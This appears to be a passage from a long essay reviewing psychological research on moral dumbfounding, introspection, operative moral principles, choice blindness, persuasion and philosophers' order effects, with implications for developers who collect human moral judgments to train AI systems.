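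Of the 22 people who said at the end that there was nothing wrong with the act, 12 had endorsed one of the reasons for condemning it, which supports their complaint particularly well. These 12 may have expected the siblings to suffer but thought the choice was the siblings' to make. So expecting harm doesn't show that someone sees it as a reason to condemn the act.

But the stricter test can also misclassify people. If Nora has a reason that she can't put into words, she won't mention it when asked, and the researchers will count her as having none. So although they can show that agreeing with a reason is too weak a test, they can't treat a failure to mention one as proof that it was absent.

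McHugh and colleagues also fairly point out that telling someone her answers conflict, as Royzman's team did when interviewing four students, puts pressure on her to make them consistent. If social pressure can create dumbfounding, as Royzman's team argued, it can also remove it. Before the interviews, four of the 53 students appeared dumbfounded, which is only just significantly more than zero (p = 0.041).

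### Other countries and other stories

Until recently, all the participants in this research came from Western countries. For *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the computer version with students in China, Indian graduates, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Most participants judged four stories. Of the 181 Indian graduates, 49 per cent said at least once that they couldn't think of a reason, as did 50 per cent of the 42 Chinese students and 39 per cent of the 253 people in the mixed group.

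These figures are high partly because people had four chances to give the answer. In India, the rate for any one story ranged from 11 to 26 per cent and averaged about 20 per cent, much as in the Western samples. All the participants had links to universities, so they don't represent their countries very well. Those in India and the mixed group answered in English.

More surprisingly, the footbridge case had the highest rate in India, at 26 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Jennifer the laboratory assistant and 18 per cent for the siblings. It is hard to believe that 47 people condemned pushing the man without any reason, when his death is such an obvious one. But they had just read several arguments against the usual objections, and may have concluded that his death no longer counted as a reason.

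McHugh and colleagues reply that such people still fit the definition of dumbfounding. Someone who has heard counterarguments to all her reasons can find another reason, change her verdict, or keep it while admitting that she can't support it. The definition is reasonable, but a person who had a reason and then lost an argument about it isn't evidence that people judge without reasons. She may have judged by that reason, and may have been right to, since the counterargument could have been bad.

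The researchers also consider whether people choose this answer because they are unsure of their reasons. They think the measure is more likely to undercount dumbfounded people than to overcount them, because people dislike admitting that they have no reason. In the 2017 interviews, those who became dumbfounded were silent for longer, expressed more doubt and tried more often to find a reason. This suggests that the experience is real and uncomfortable, but we can't tell from this whether they were searching for a reason they had already used or trying to make one up.

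The rate of dumbfounding can't show whether Haidt or his critics are right. Few people should be at a loss for a reason if people usually judge by reasons, but the same is true if they are usually good at inventing them. McHugh and colleagues explain their low rates by people's ability to invent reasons, while Royzman's team would say that people had judged by reasons. Haidt's claim that most moral reasoning comes after the verdict could be true even if nobody were ever dumbfounded.

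### Why a reason might be hard to find

McHugh's group explains dumbfounding by treating moral judgment as categorization. On this account, people learn to sort acts into right and wrong much as they learn other categories, often without anyone stating a rule, and with practice they do it automatically. Suppose your colleague Sam starts repeating something another colleague told him in confidence. You feel uncomfortable, change the subject and resolve not to tell Sam anything sensitive. You have treated his behaviour as wrong without calling it wrong or asking yourself why. If this happens often enough, the category becomes stable, although you have never considered the reasons for it.

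This could explain why people have few arguments for their taboos. People rarely discuss incest, so they may learn that it is wrong without hearing anyone defend the claim. In January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, and did not address the petitioner's arguments. The account also allows for people who learned a rule by deliberate reasoning and then applied it until it became automatic. It predicts dumbfounding in many populations and for many kinds of story, as McHugh and colleagues found. But that finding does little to favor this account, because other explanations also allow for some people in every population being unable to give reasons. The footbridge result also fits poorly with the explanation of taboos, since people often discuss the wrongness of killing.

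If the account is right, Nora may lack a reason even though there is a good one. The people who taught her to avoid incest, or the people who taught them, may have seen it harm families and passed on the judgment without the reason.

Experiments suggest that mental load can make it harder for people to give reasons for their moral verdicts. McHugh (2018) reported four studies in which people tried to defend their verdicts while doing another mental task. The task made them less likely to identify reasons in two of the studies, but not the other two. A preregistered experiment with 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), found that load reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding, but didn't change verdicts.

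The distracting task more likely made people's reasons harder to retrieve than destroyed them, in which case some dumbfounded people do have reasons. But Haidt could say that the task interfered with inventing reasons, and he would expect the verdicts to stay the same because they never depended on the invented reasons. The experiment does show that whether a person can give a reason depends partly on how much attention she can spare, so failing to give one is weak evidence that she has none.

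### How to tell the explanations apart

The evidence is strongest for disallowed reasons, because Royzman's students said explicitly that they had held back what they believed. A few people still seem unable to give a reason after researchers account for this, and nobody in these studies established whether they had no reason or one they couldn't express. An experiment to settle the matter would need to vary what people are allowed to say and measure their verdicts instead of their explanations.

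Participants would first judge Julie and Mark and write down any reasons they had. Everyone would then get the usual rebuttals, but half would also get a statement that they could give any kind of reason, including one that the story contradicts. The statement shouldn't list examples, or people might simply agree with them, as Pat did. If far fewer people in this half said they had no reason, the usual procedure must have been disallowing reasons.

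A few weeks later, participants who still said they had no reason would judge altered versions of the story. In one, Julie and Mark grew up in separate families and have only just met. In another, they are adopted siblings who grew up together. If Nora condemns the adopted siblings but not the pair who have just met, her verdict seems to depend on family life rather than shared genes. The researchers would then ask her whether that difference matters morally, because verdicts can also depend on features that people reject as reasons, such as whether someone pushes a man or opens a trapdoor. If Nora recognizes family life as what had bothered her, she probably had a reason that she couldn't put into words. If her verdict stays the same whatever the researchers change, or changes only with features she thinks irrelevant, Haidt's interpretation becomes much more plausible. Perhaps one person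 in six would admit to having no reason, so the experiment might need 1,500 participants to find 250 who do.

When an annotator writes only "it's just wrong", a developer could use a shorter version of this procedure. She could tell the annotator that any sort of reason is welcome and then ask about two or three altered versions of the case. If she threw such comments away, she would be left with the verdicts of people who are good at producing reasons or who had more time and attention to give, and neither group is necessarily better at telling right from wrong.

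## Whether the principles people cite are the ones their judgments follow

The reason people give for a moral judgment may not be what led them to it. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of a case and asking people why they judged as they did. If the change alters people's verdicts but nobody mentions the feature, their explanations leave out something that influenced their judgments.

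### Four identical pairs of stockings

Haidt's doubts about self-knowledge go back to a test of this kind on shoppers. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while testing the influence of smell. They weren't sure what caused it, but they suggest that shoppers may habitually hold off choosing until they have seen the later items.

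In their view, people in this position ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, rather than observing the cause, and often find the answer in a theory their whole culture shares. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he strongly disliked had come. His answer could still be true, since the common theory may fit his case.

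If that is how people explain themselves, an outsider who knows the common theories should explain them just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application to a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

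For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects of the details almost perfectly (r = 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the readers' reports correlated at −0.31 with the real effects. For ratings of her sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were close to zero, and the outsiders did about as badly on all three traits.

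People also misjudge what influences their behavior in morally important situations. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. The participants denied that the other witnesses had influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The stockings also differed only in position, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, whereas someone who condemns a lie has at least one good reason available.

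Critics who reanalysed the job-application experiment concluded that people did have some access to their own mental processes. The original analysis correlated averages across many readers, and averages can hide accurate self-knowledge. If one reader liked the applicant less for spilling coffee and another liked her more, both could report this correctly, but the two effects would cancel out in the average.

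*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed best, without knowing why it seemed best. That is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help a developer who wants to predict the shopper's next choice. The developer needs to know about the effect of position, which the shopper can't report.

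*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tests the general claim in five studies. People chose between options that differed in several ways, as homes to rent do, and reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared each report with a computational model's estimate of how the person had actually chosen. Morris describes the result as evidence that people can introspect on the processes behind their choices. This is consistent with the stocking study, because Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate about influences that are noticeable and plausible. Most people know that rent and location could affect their choice of a home, but few suspect that whether stockings are on the left or right could affect which pair they choose.

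### Three principles and eighteen pairs of cases

People may recognize that some features affect their moral verdicts but be unaware of the influence of others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three such features in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, expressing each as a principle.

- The action principle: harm that someone causes by acting is worse than equal harm that she causes by failing to act.
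- The means principle: harm that someone intends as a means to her goal is worse than equal harm that she foresees as a side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.
- The contact principle: harm that someone causes by touching the victim is worse than equal harm without contact.

Four of the cases show how the test works. In each, a runaway boxcar threatens five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall. Frank pushes the man off by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track. If people judge Evan more harshly than Jeff, they are following the action principle. If they judge Frank more harshly than Evan, they are following the contact principle. If they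 judge Evan more harshly than Dennis, they are following the means principle.

The researchers wrote 18 such pairs, six for each principle, and 332 visitors to a website rated every case from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. All three principles are therefore good candidates for *operative principles*, the rules that best predict a person's verdicts across cases, whether or not she can state them.

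Participants then saw some of the pairs they had judged in line with a principle and explained why they had rated the two cases differently. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases that could account for the ratings. Of the sufficient explanations, 95 per cent named the difference the pair was designed to test. The table gives shares of the 526 explanations, not of the participants, because each person could explain up to five pairs.

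| What people said about the pair | Action | Contact | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify their ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Claimed a mistake or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

So people are more aware of some of the principles that guide their judgments than of others. They could usually state the action principle, but they seldom stated the means principle, even while looking at two cases that differed only in that respect. They could often identify physical contact as the difference, but some then rejected it as a justification. One participant admitted to being fooled because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that this view "is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues think these people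 judged by intuition, inferred from their own ratings what they must have responded to, and then decided that it was morally irrelevant.

Careless ratings can't easily account for why people gave sufficient explanations nearly twice as often for the contact pairs as for the means pairs. Someone who gave one case a 4 and the other a 5 without much thought would have nothing to explain, and might truthfully say that she had made a mistake. The means pairs may have included more people like this, but the average difference in ratings was about the same for both kinds of pair, roughly half a point.

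The high figure for the action principle should also be treated with caution. Cushman and colleagues grant that people could have worked out the principle only when asked to explain their judgments, so their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. Almost everyone is also familiar with the idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it. People may have explained their verdicts correctly because a common theory happened to fit, as happened when Nisbett and Bellows's readers were right about intelligence. Researchers could test this by asking people who hadn't judged the cases to guess what influenced others' verdicts.

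Participants in this experiment also had to explain less than the students interviewed about Julie and Mark. They needed to say which difference they had responded to, but not why it should matter. Haidt's dumbfounded students might have met that standard because, as Cushman and colleagues point out, a simple rule against sex between siblings would account for their verdicts.

### Ned and Oscar

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, examined the means principle more closely, using responses from about 5,000 people in 120 countries, most of them in English-speaking countries. In the switch case, 89 per cent said turning the train was permissible, but only 11 per cent said the same of shoving the man in the footbridge case. These cases differ in several ways, so the researchers also wrote a pair that differs in only one.

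In a case much like the one with the looping side track, Ned can throw a switch that sends a runaway train into a heavy man, whose body will slow it long enough for five others to escape. Oscar has the same choice, except that a heavy object would slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Throwing the switch kills one man and saves five in both cases, but only Ned needs the man to be there. Among people who saw just one of these cases first, 56 per cent said Ned may throw the switch and 72 per cent said Oscar may. The difference appeared in every group large enough to test, including men and women, Catholics and Protestants, and people with and without some education in moral philosophy.

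Few people could explain their judgments. The researchers discarded the answers of 267 of the 597 people who approved of turning the train in the switch case but not of shoving the man, because those 267 had left the explanation blank or added facts to the story. Only 30 per cent of the remaining 330 named a factual difference between the cases and based their judgments on it. The figure was 41 per cent for people who had read some moral philosophy and 27 per cent for the rest. A common insufficient answer was that five lives outweigh one in the first case and that killing is wrong in the second, with no explanation of why the numbers no longer mattered.

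The results for Ned and Oscar are more striking but come from far fewer people. Only 5.8 per cent of people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently, so the researchers wrote to people who had seen only one, on average 20 weeks later, and asked about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 approved of Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. The researchers excluded 45 of these because they left the explanation blank or added facts to the cases. Three of the remaining 23 could explain the difference, which is 13 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 34 per cent.

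Discarding so many answers makes these figures hard to interpret. If we count every discarded answer about the first pair as a failure, the share of sufficient explanations falls from 30 to about 17 per cent. But someone who said that the man on the track was being reckless may really have judged on that basis, even though the story didn't mention recklessness. Royzman's students likewise had doubts about Julie and Mark that the story ruled out. We can more safely conclude that people who stuck to the facts usually couldn't say what separated the cases than that they had no idea why they judged as they did.

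The 5.8 per cent figure also has two possible explanations. Hauser and colleagues think people answered both questions alike because the cases looked so similar. Some people may instead have noticed the difference and decided it wasn't important enough to change their answer.

### Arguing for the opposite answer

If people infer their reasons from common theories, they should be able to explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues, a group of researchers in Sweden, built a method around this idea. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but complained that no experimental programme was continuing its work. In their technique, called choice blindness, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for something she rejected, then ask her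 to explain the choice.

In the first experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other picture. They missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight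 crime and terrorism.

The researchers put the statements they planned to reverse on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned to the second page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. A woman who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email would turn back to a page that showed her strongly agreeing that it should be permitted. The researcher asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been changed.

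Participants who rated general principles noticed about a third of the reversals straight away, and those who rated current issues noticed nearly half. After the researchers had shown them the trick and asked whether they had suspected anything, a little over half of all the reversals were still undetected. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three judges who didn't know the original ratings read what participants had said and agreed unanimously that 53 per cent had argued for the opposite of their first opinion at least once. Participants also argued more strongly when the altered rating was more extreme.

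An obvious objection is that these people had no firm opinions to begin with. Someone who has never thought much about government surveillance might tick a box, read the answer back and assume it is what she meant. The researcher also summed up each answer in a question such as "so you do agree that...?", which would make the answer easier to accept.

The data partly support this reply. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, and politically active participants noticed reversals on current issues more often than reversals of general principles. But people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the strongest ratings. The typical missed reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so these weren't mostly answers near the middle. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

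Later research suggests that choice blindness extends beyond trivial choices and a single laboratory. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers have replicated it in various domains. The *Self-Relevance* study found that the personal relevance of a choice made no difference to choice blindness in adolescents and children. That counts somewhat against the idea that people miss swaps only when they don't care, although a choice can be relevant to a teenager without involving a moral conviction. Nobody has shown that people would accept a reversal of a belief they have defended for years, and it seems unlikely that many would.

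Hall and colleagues think these results support Haidt but also pose a problem for him. People constructed their arguments after the fact, as he would expect. But if a strong intuition had produced their original answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong when they read it aloud, and often it didn't.

The experiment supports the suspicion that Daniel could have defended the doctor's lie just as fluently. Many people seem able to argue for either side when they believe that side is theirs, so a fluent argument is weak evidence of what produced a verdict. However, some of these statements have good reasons on both sides. Monitoring email can help catch criminals, and it can also invade people's privacy, so a woman who argues for monitoring and then against it may cite a good reason each time.

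### One person, two systems

Suppose a developer collecting moral judgments shows Elena several cases like Oscar's, where a death would be a side effect of saving five people. She approves of saving the five, and each time she explains that we should save the most lives. The developer then asks only for her verdicts on a second batch, which includes cases where the death would be a means, like Ned's and the footbridge case with Frank. She rejects all of these. Although her stated reason is "save the most lives", her judgments follow the principle that we may let one person die to save more only if the death isn't the means of saving them.

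The developer trains one system on Elena's stated reason and another on the principle her judgments follow. The table shows the two systems' answers in three cases and the share of first responses in Hauser and colleagues' study that allowed the act.

| Case | System taught "save the most lives" | System taught Elena's operative principle | Share of people who allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar: a man is standing in front of the object that will stop the train | Throw the switch | Throw the switch | 72% |
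| Ned: the man's own body will stop the train | Throw the switch | Don't throw it | 56% |
| Frank: shoving a man off the footbridge will stop the train | Shove him | Don't shove him | 11% |

The second system predicts Elena's verdicts better because her operative principle is, by definition, the rule that best predicts them. But, as with Daniel, her verdicts don't settle which considerations count.

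Other people's judgments don't show that a system's rule is right either. The first system disagrees with the majority about Frank, and the second disagrees with it about Ned. If a third system matched the majority in all three cases, that would show only that its rule fits what most people say, and most people could be wrong about Ned.

If the developer showed Elena the cases of Ned and Oscar side by side, she might decide that both men should throw the switch because the act is the same. She would then be treating her operative principle as a mistake, as some participants did with physical contact. Or she might say that Ned would be using the man and Oscar wouldn't, a distinction she had never managed to put into words. Her stated reason would then have been incomplete, and the second system would be closer to what she believes on reflection. Her earlier verdicts would be the same in both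 cases.

Finding out where the operative principle comes from might help, but it wouldn't settle the question. Cushman and Young (2011) report that the distinctions between acts and omissions, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent nonmoral situations, and they give evidence that these representations explain the effect of both distinctions on moral verdicts. The means principle might then be a by-product of how the mind tracks plans in general, which would make it look less like a moral insight. But if it matters morally whether a death is part of someone's plan, a good judge would need a general ability to track plans.

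The choice between the two systems would matter well beyond trains. Both might send a scarce vaccine to the larger of two towns, knowing that somebody in the smaller one will die without it. But if infecting one unwilling person with a deadly disease would speed up a vaccine and save thousands, the first system would approve and the second would refuse. Most of us would be glad of the refusal, though a system that learned from verdicts alone would probably also learn to treat physical contact as morally important. A developer who relies on stated reasons risks losing principles that people would keep if they could put them into words. Relying on verdicts can preserve principles that people would give up. Developers should therefore take the cases where the two systems disagree back to Elena, and to people who disagree with her.

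## Whether argument and training change moral verdicts

Taking disputed cases back to Elena is useful only if she can change her mind for a good reason. The developer learns little from asking again if no argument can persuade her, and if any fluent argument can, her new verdict deserves no more trust than her old one. Haidt expected arguments to change few minds when feelings are strong, and thought that those that succeed usually do so by prompting a new intuition. Experimenters have found it much easier to measure whether people change their verdicts than whether they do so because the argument is good.

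### A strong argument, a weak one and two minutes to think

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene compared strong and weak arguments. Participants read about Julie and Mark, the siblings who sleep together, and then read an argument that the act was acceptable. The weak argument was that their lovemaking adds to the love in the world. The strong one was that people evolved an aversion to incest because inbreeding harms children, so the aversion is a poor guide when a couple uses contraception. Some participants judged the act immediately, and others had extra time to think first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among participants who had extra time.

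We should expect this pattern if people reason about what they read. Readers need a moment's thought to notice that "more love in the world" would excuse almost any affair.

The result hasn't held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, both considerably larger than the original. Participants had either no time to reflect or two minutes. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a detectable difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument did very slightly better than the weak one, but time to reflect didn't increase its advantage. FORRT's atlas entry for the original paper, also titled *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two more failed replications. The one it describes was of a different experiment, on whether puzzles that prompt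 reflection make people's verdicts more utilitarian.

So there is little reason to think two minutes of reflection helps people tell these two arguments apart. But the strong argument answers only some of the objections to what Julie and Mark did. Nora, who doubts that siblings could do this without damaging their relationship, can accept all its claims about evolution and contraception and still condemn Julie and Mark. She would be right not to change her verdict, because the argument doesn't address her reason. In a fairer test, researchers would find out what each participant objects to and then answer that objection.

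### Why people keep their first answer

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) gave participants dilemmas with two options. Participants chose one, read reasons for that option, the other, or both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their decision slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones. Whichever reasons they read, participants were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. They also rated the reasons for their own side more favourably, and Stanley and colleagues think this bias partly explains why they kept their decisions.

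The ratings also have a less damaging explanation. If Ruth decided against the doctor's lie because it would breach the patient's trust, she will naturally rate that reason highly when she sees it on a list. Her rating would then reflect the reason she judged by rather than a bias. To tell the two apart, researchers could use the Swedish group's trick and make people believe they had chosen the other option. If their ratings then favored the reasons for that option, the cause would be their belief that they had chosen it.

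A choice between two options can also hide a change in confidence. Suppose Daniel is 80 per cent confident (odds of 4 to 1) that the doctor shouldn't lie. He then reads an opposing argument that should halve those odds, and they fall to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. Daniel has given the argument the right weight, but a researcher who records only his choice will count him as unmoved.

People's moral judgments shift from one occasion to another, but not always because of reasons. Rehren (2020) compared the stability of several kinds of moral judgment over time and found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons. Any experiment on argument therefore needs a group that judges twice without reading an argument, so that ordinary wavering isn't mistaken for persuasion.

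Prompting people to think of their own reasons can also affect their verdicts. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, a January 2025 news report, describes experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which participants told to think about reasons became more sensitive to moral norms. Time spent deliberating didn't consistently explain the increase. The increase is a problem for the view that deontological verdicts come only from automatic reactions. But the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought of, so we can't tell whether better reasons produced a bigger shift.

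### A class on the ethics of eating meat

These experiments use short texts and mostly imaginary cases. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, looked at what students bought for lunch. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat after a class on the subject. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors but report eating about as much.

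The study began with 1,332 students in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The rest read and discussed Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to effective charities.

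The assignment was only partly random. In the spring term, most students enrolled in paired discussion groups without knowing which would cover meat, but the researchers couldn't repeat this in the autumn. Teaching assistants volunteered for one topic or the other, and everyone who taught the meat classes was vegetarian.

About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also had records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 students who paid with their student cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent after the meat class but stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Hardly anyone became vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut back a little,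 and the change lasted at least several weeks.

A second measure showed no effect. Students got a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group about 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. Only a third of the vouchers were used, so the study could easily have missed a difference of five or six percentage points.

The change in students' opinions may not explain the change in what they bought for lunch, because students who condemned factory-farmed meat most strongly bought only slightly less of it than the others (r = −0.13). Some may have cut back without changing their view, perhaps because they already disapproved and the class prompted them to act.

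Students in the charity group also read a serious argument that much of their spending was wrong. Afterwards they were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the argument may have backfired, or that it gave students a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up. An argument's effect evidently depends on what people would have to do if they accepted it, as well as on how good it is.

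### The argument, the film and the teacher

The film or the vegetarian teachers might have caused most of the effect in the first study. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) varied both. All 730 students in the analysis read and discussed Rachels, but only about half the discussion groups began with the film, and most of the teaching assistants weren't vegetarian. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The researchers had purchase records for 113 of these students and for 226 others who hadn't taken the classes.

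| | Film and discussion | Discussion only | No class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, before and after | 35%, then 51% | 37%, then 56% | Not asked |
| Took the 24-hour pledge | 36% | 41% | Not asked |
| Purchases containing meat, before and after | 30%, then 21% | 30%, then 25% | 31%, then 30% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat, before and after | 51%, then 37% | 50%, then 47% | 52%, then 53% |

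Students' opinions changed just as much without the film. Its effect on purchases is less clear. Without the film, the drop in all purchases was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the drop in larger purchases wasn't significant. Far fewer students had used their cards than the researchers expected, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The film probably wasn't necessary, but it may have affected what students ate.

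The teachers' own diets seem to have had little effect on what students bought. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among students with vegetarian teachers and from 28 to 23 per cent among the rest. But students condemned meat more when their teacher had told them she was vegetarian than when she had told them she wasn't. Classmates may have had more influence. The share of students who took the pledge ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across discussion groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced that he or she would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

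Even without the film, the students read about how farmed animals suffer and heard what their classmates thought. None of them discussed a bad argument for vegetarianism or learned the facts about farming without an argument. The 2023 paper also describes a study by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students heard a different case for eating less meat, based on the climate and their own health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases, though it drifted back over the year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat-eating as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. If those philosophers are right, the students in Schwitzgebel's study moved in the right direction, but they may have done so for reasons unrelated to the quality of Rachels's argument.

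### Trained philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers have had years of training, far more than one class provides. When experiments showed that irrelevant features influence ordinary people's moral intuitions, some philosophers replied that experts would do better, which is known as the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses this reply.

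Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the effect of philosophical training by changing the order in which people read pairs of familiar cases. People who read the switch case first tend to approve of diverting the trolley, then reject pushing the man off the footbridge. People who read the footbridge case first are more likely to judge the two cases alike, mostly because they judge the switch case more harshly. The order shouldn't matter, since everyone reads both cases, yet it affected philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as other people.

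The participants then said whether they accepted various general principles, including the means principle, or doctrine of double effect. Philosophers who had read the footbridge case first were less likely to endorse it, apparently because they adjusted the principle to fit verdicts that depended partly on the order in which they happened to read the cases. Order didn't affect whether non-philosophers endorsed this principle, but it did affect whether they endorsed one about acts and omissions, on which philosophers' views were stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat these results about principles as tentative. If the results are right, philosophical training can make people better at fitting a principle to whatever verdict they have just given, as Greene suspected of Kant.

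Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

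Besides the trolley cases, participants judged a well-known problem about wording. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A will save 200. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Other participants read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under A, 600 people will die, and under B there is a three in four chance that all 800 will. People usually prefer the certain result when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the outcomes are identical.

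The wording and order of the problems substantially affected the philosophers, at least as much as they affected the other academics. Reflection didn't reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the problems, had held a stable opinion on them beforehand, or claimed expertise on those issues.

Training in philosophy may still help with reasoning. The 2015 paper cites research in which philosophers did better than others on arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments and evidence. Someone can be good at finding the flaw in an argument and still have unstable reactions to a case. Fifteen seconds is also a short time to reflect, and these philosophers answered alone, with nobody to object, which is where Mercier and Sperber would expect reasoning to help least.

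Still, training alone may not improve moral reasoning. A developer who wants an AI system to follow idealized human reasoning might hire ethicists to judge cases or, as in *MoReBench*, to write the criteria for judging them. If the ethicists all see the cases in the same order, the system may learn a pattern that depends on that order and that all of them would reject. The developer could show different experts the cases in different orders and treat any verdict that changes as unsettled. But she would have to know to check for order effects, because the experts who felt most sure of their views were no less susceptible to them.

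### Reasons from a machine

AI systems can also supply the reasons, and may influence the verdicts that developers collect. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, where 165 people answered 18 dilemmas resembling the trolley problem. A control group answered without outside influence. Other participants first heard answers from a human majority on a video call, from a supposed AI system, or from the same system with a sentence or two of justification. The human majority were the researchers' accomplices, and the "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, both the accomplices and the "AI" gave answers that went against generally accepted norms.

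By the researchers' measure, people who heard the AI's reasons conformed more than people who heard only its answers (d = 0.80, p = 0.001), and they didn't differ detectably from people who faced the human majority (p = 0.60). One passage in the paper appears to report a significant difference between the group that heard reasons and the human-majority group, but the paper's table shows that those figures compare the answers-only group with the human-majority group.

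The measure is a more serious problem. Venerina and colleagues calculated how far each person's answers were from the "predicted" ones and interpreted a small distance as conformity. But they say they derived the predicted answers from the control group, which nobody had tried to influence. If that is literally true, a small distance would mean independence, and the ranking of the groups would be reversed. Their conclusion depends on "predicted" meaning the answers that the accomplices and the AI gave.

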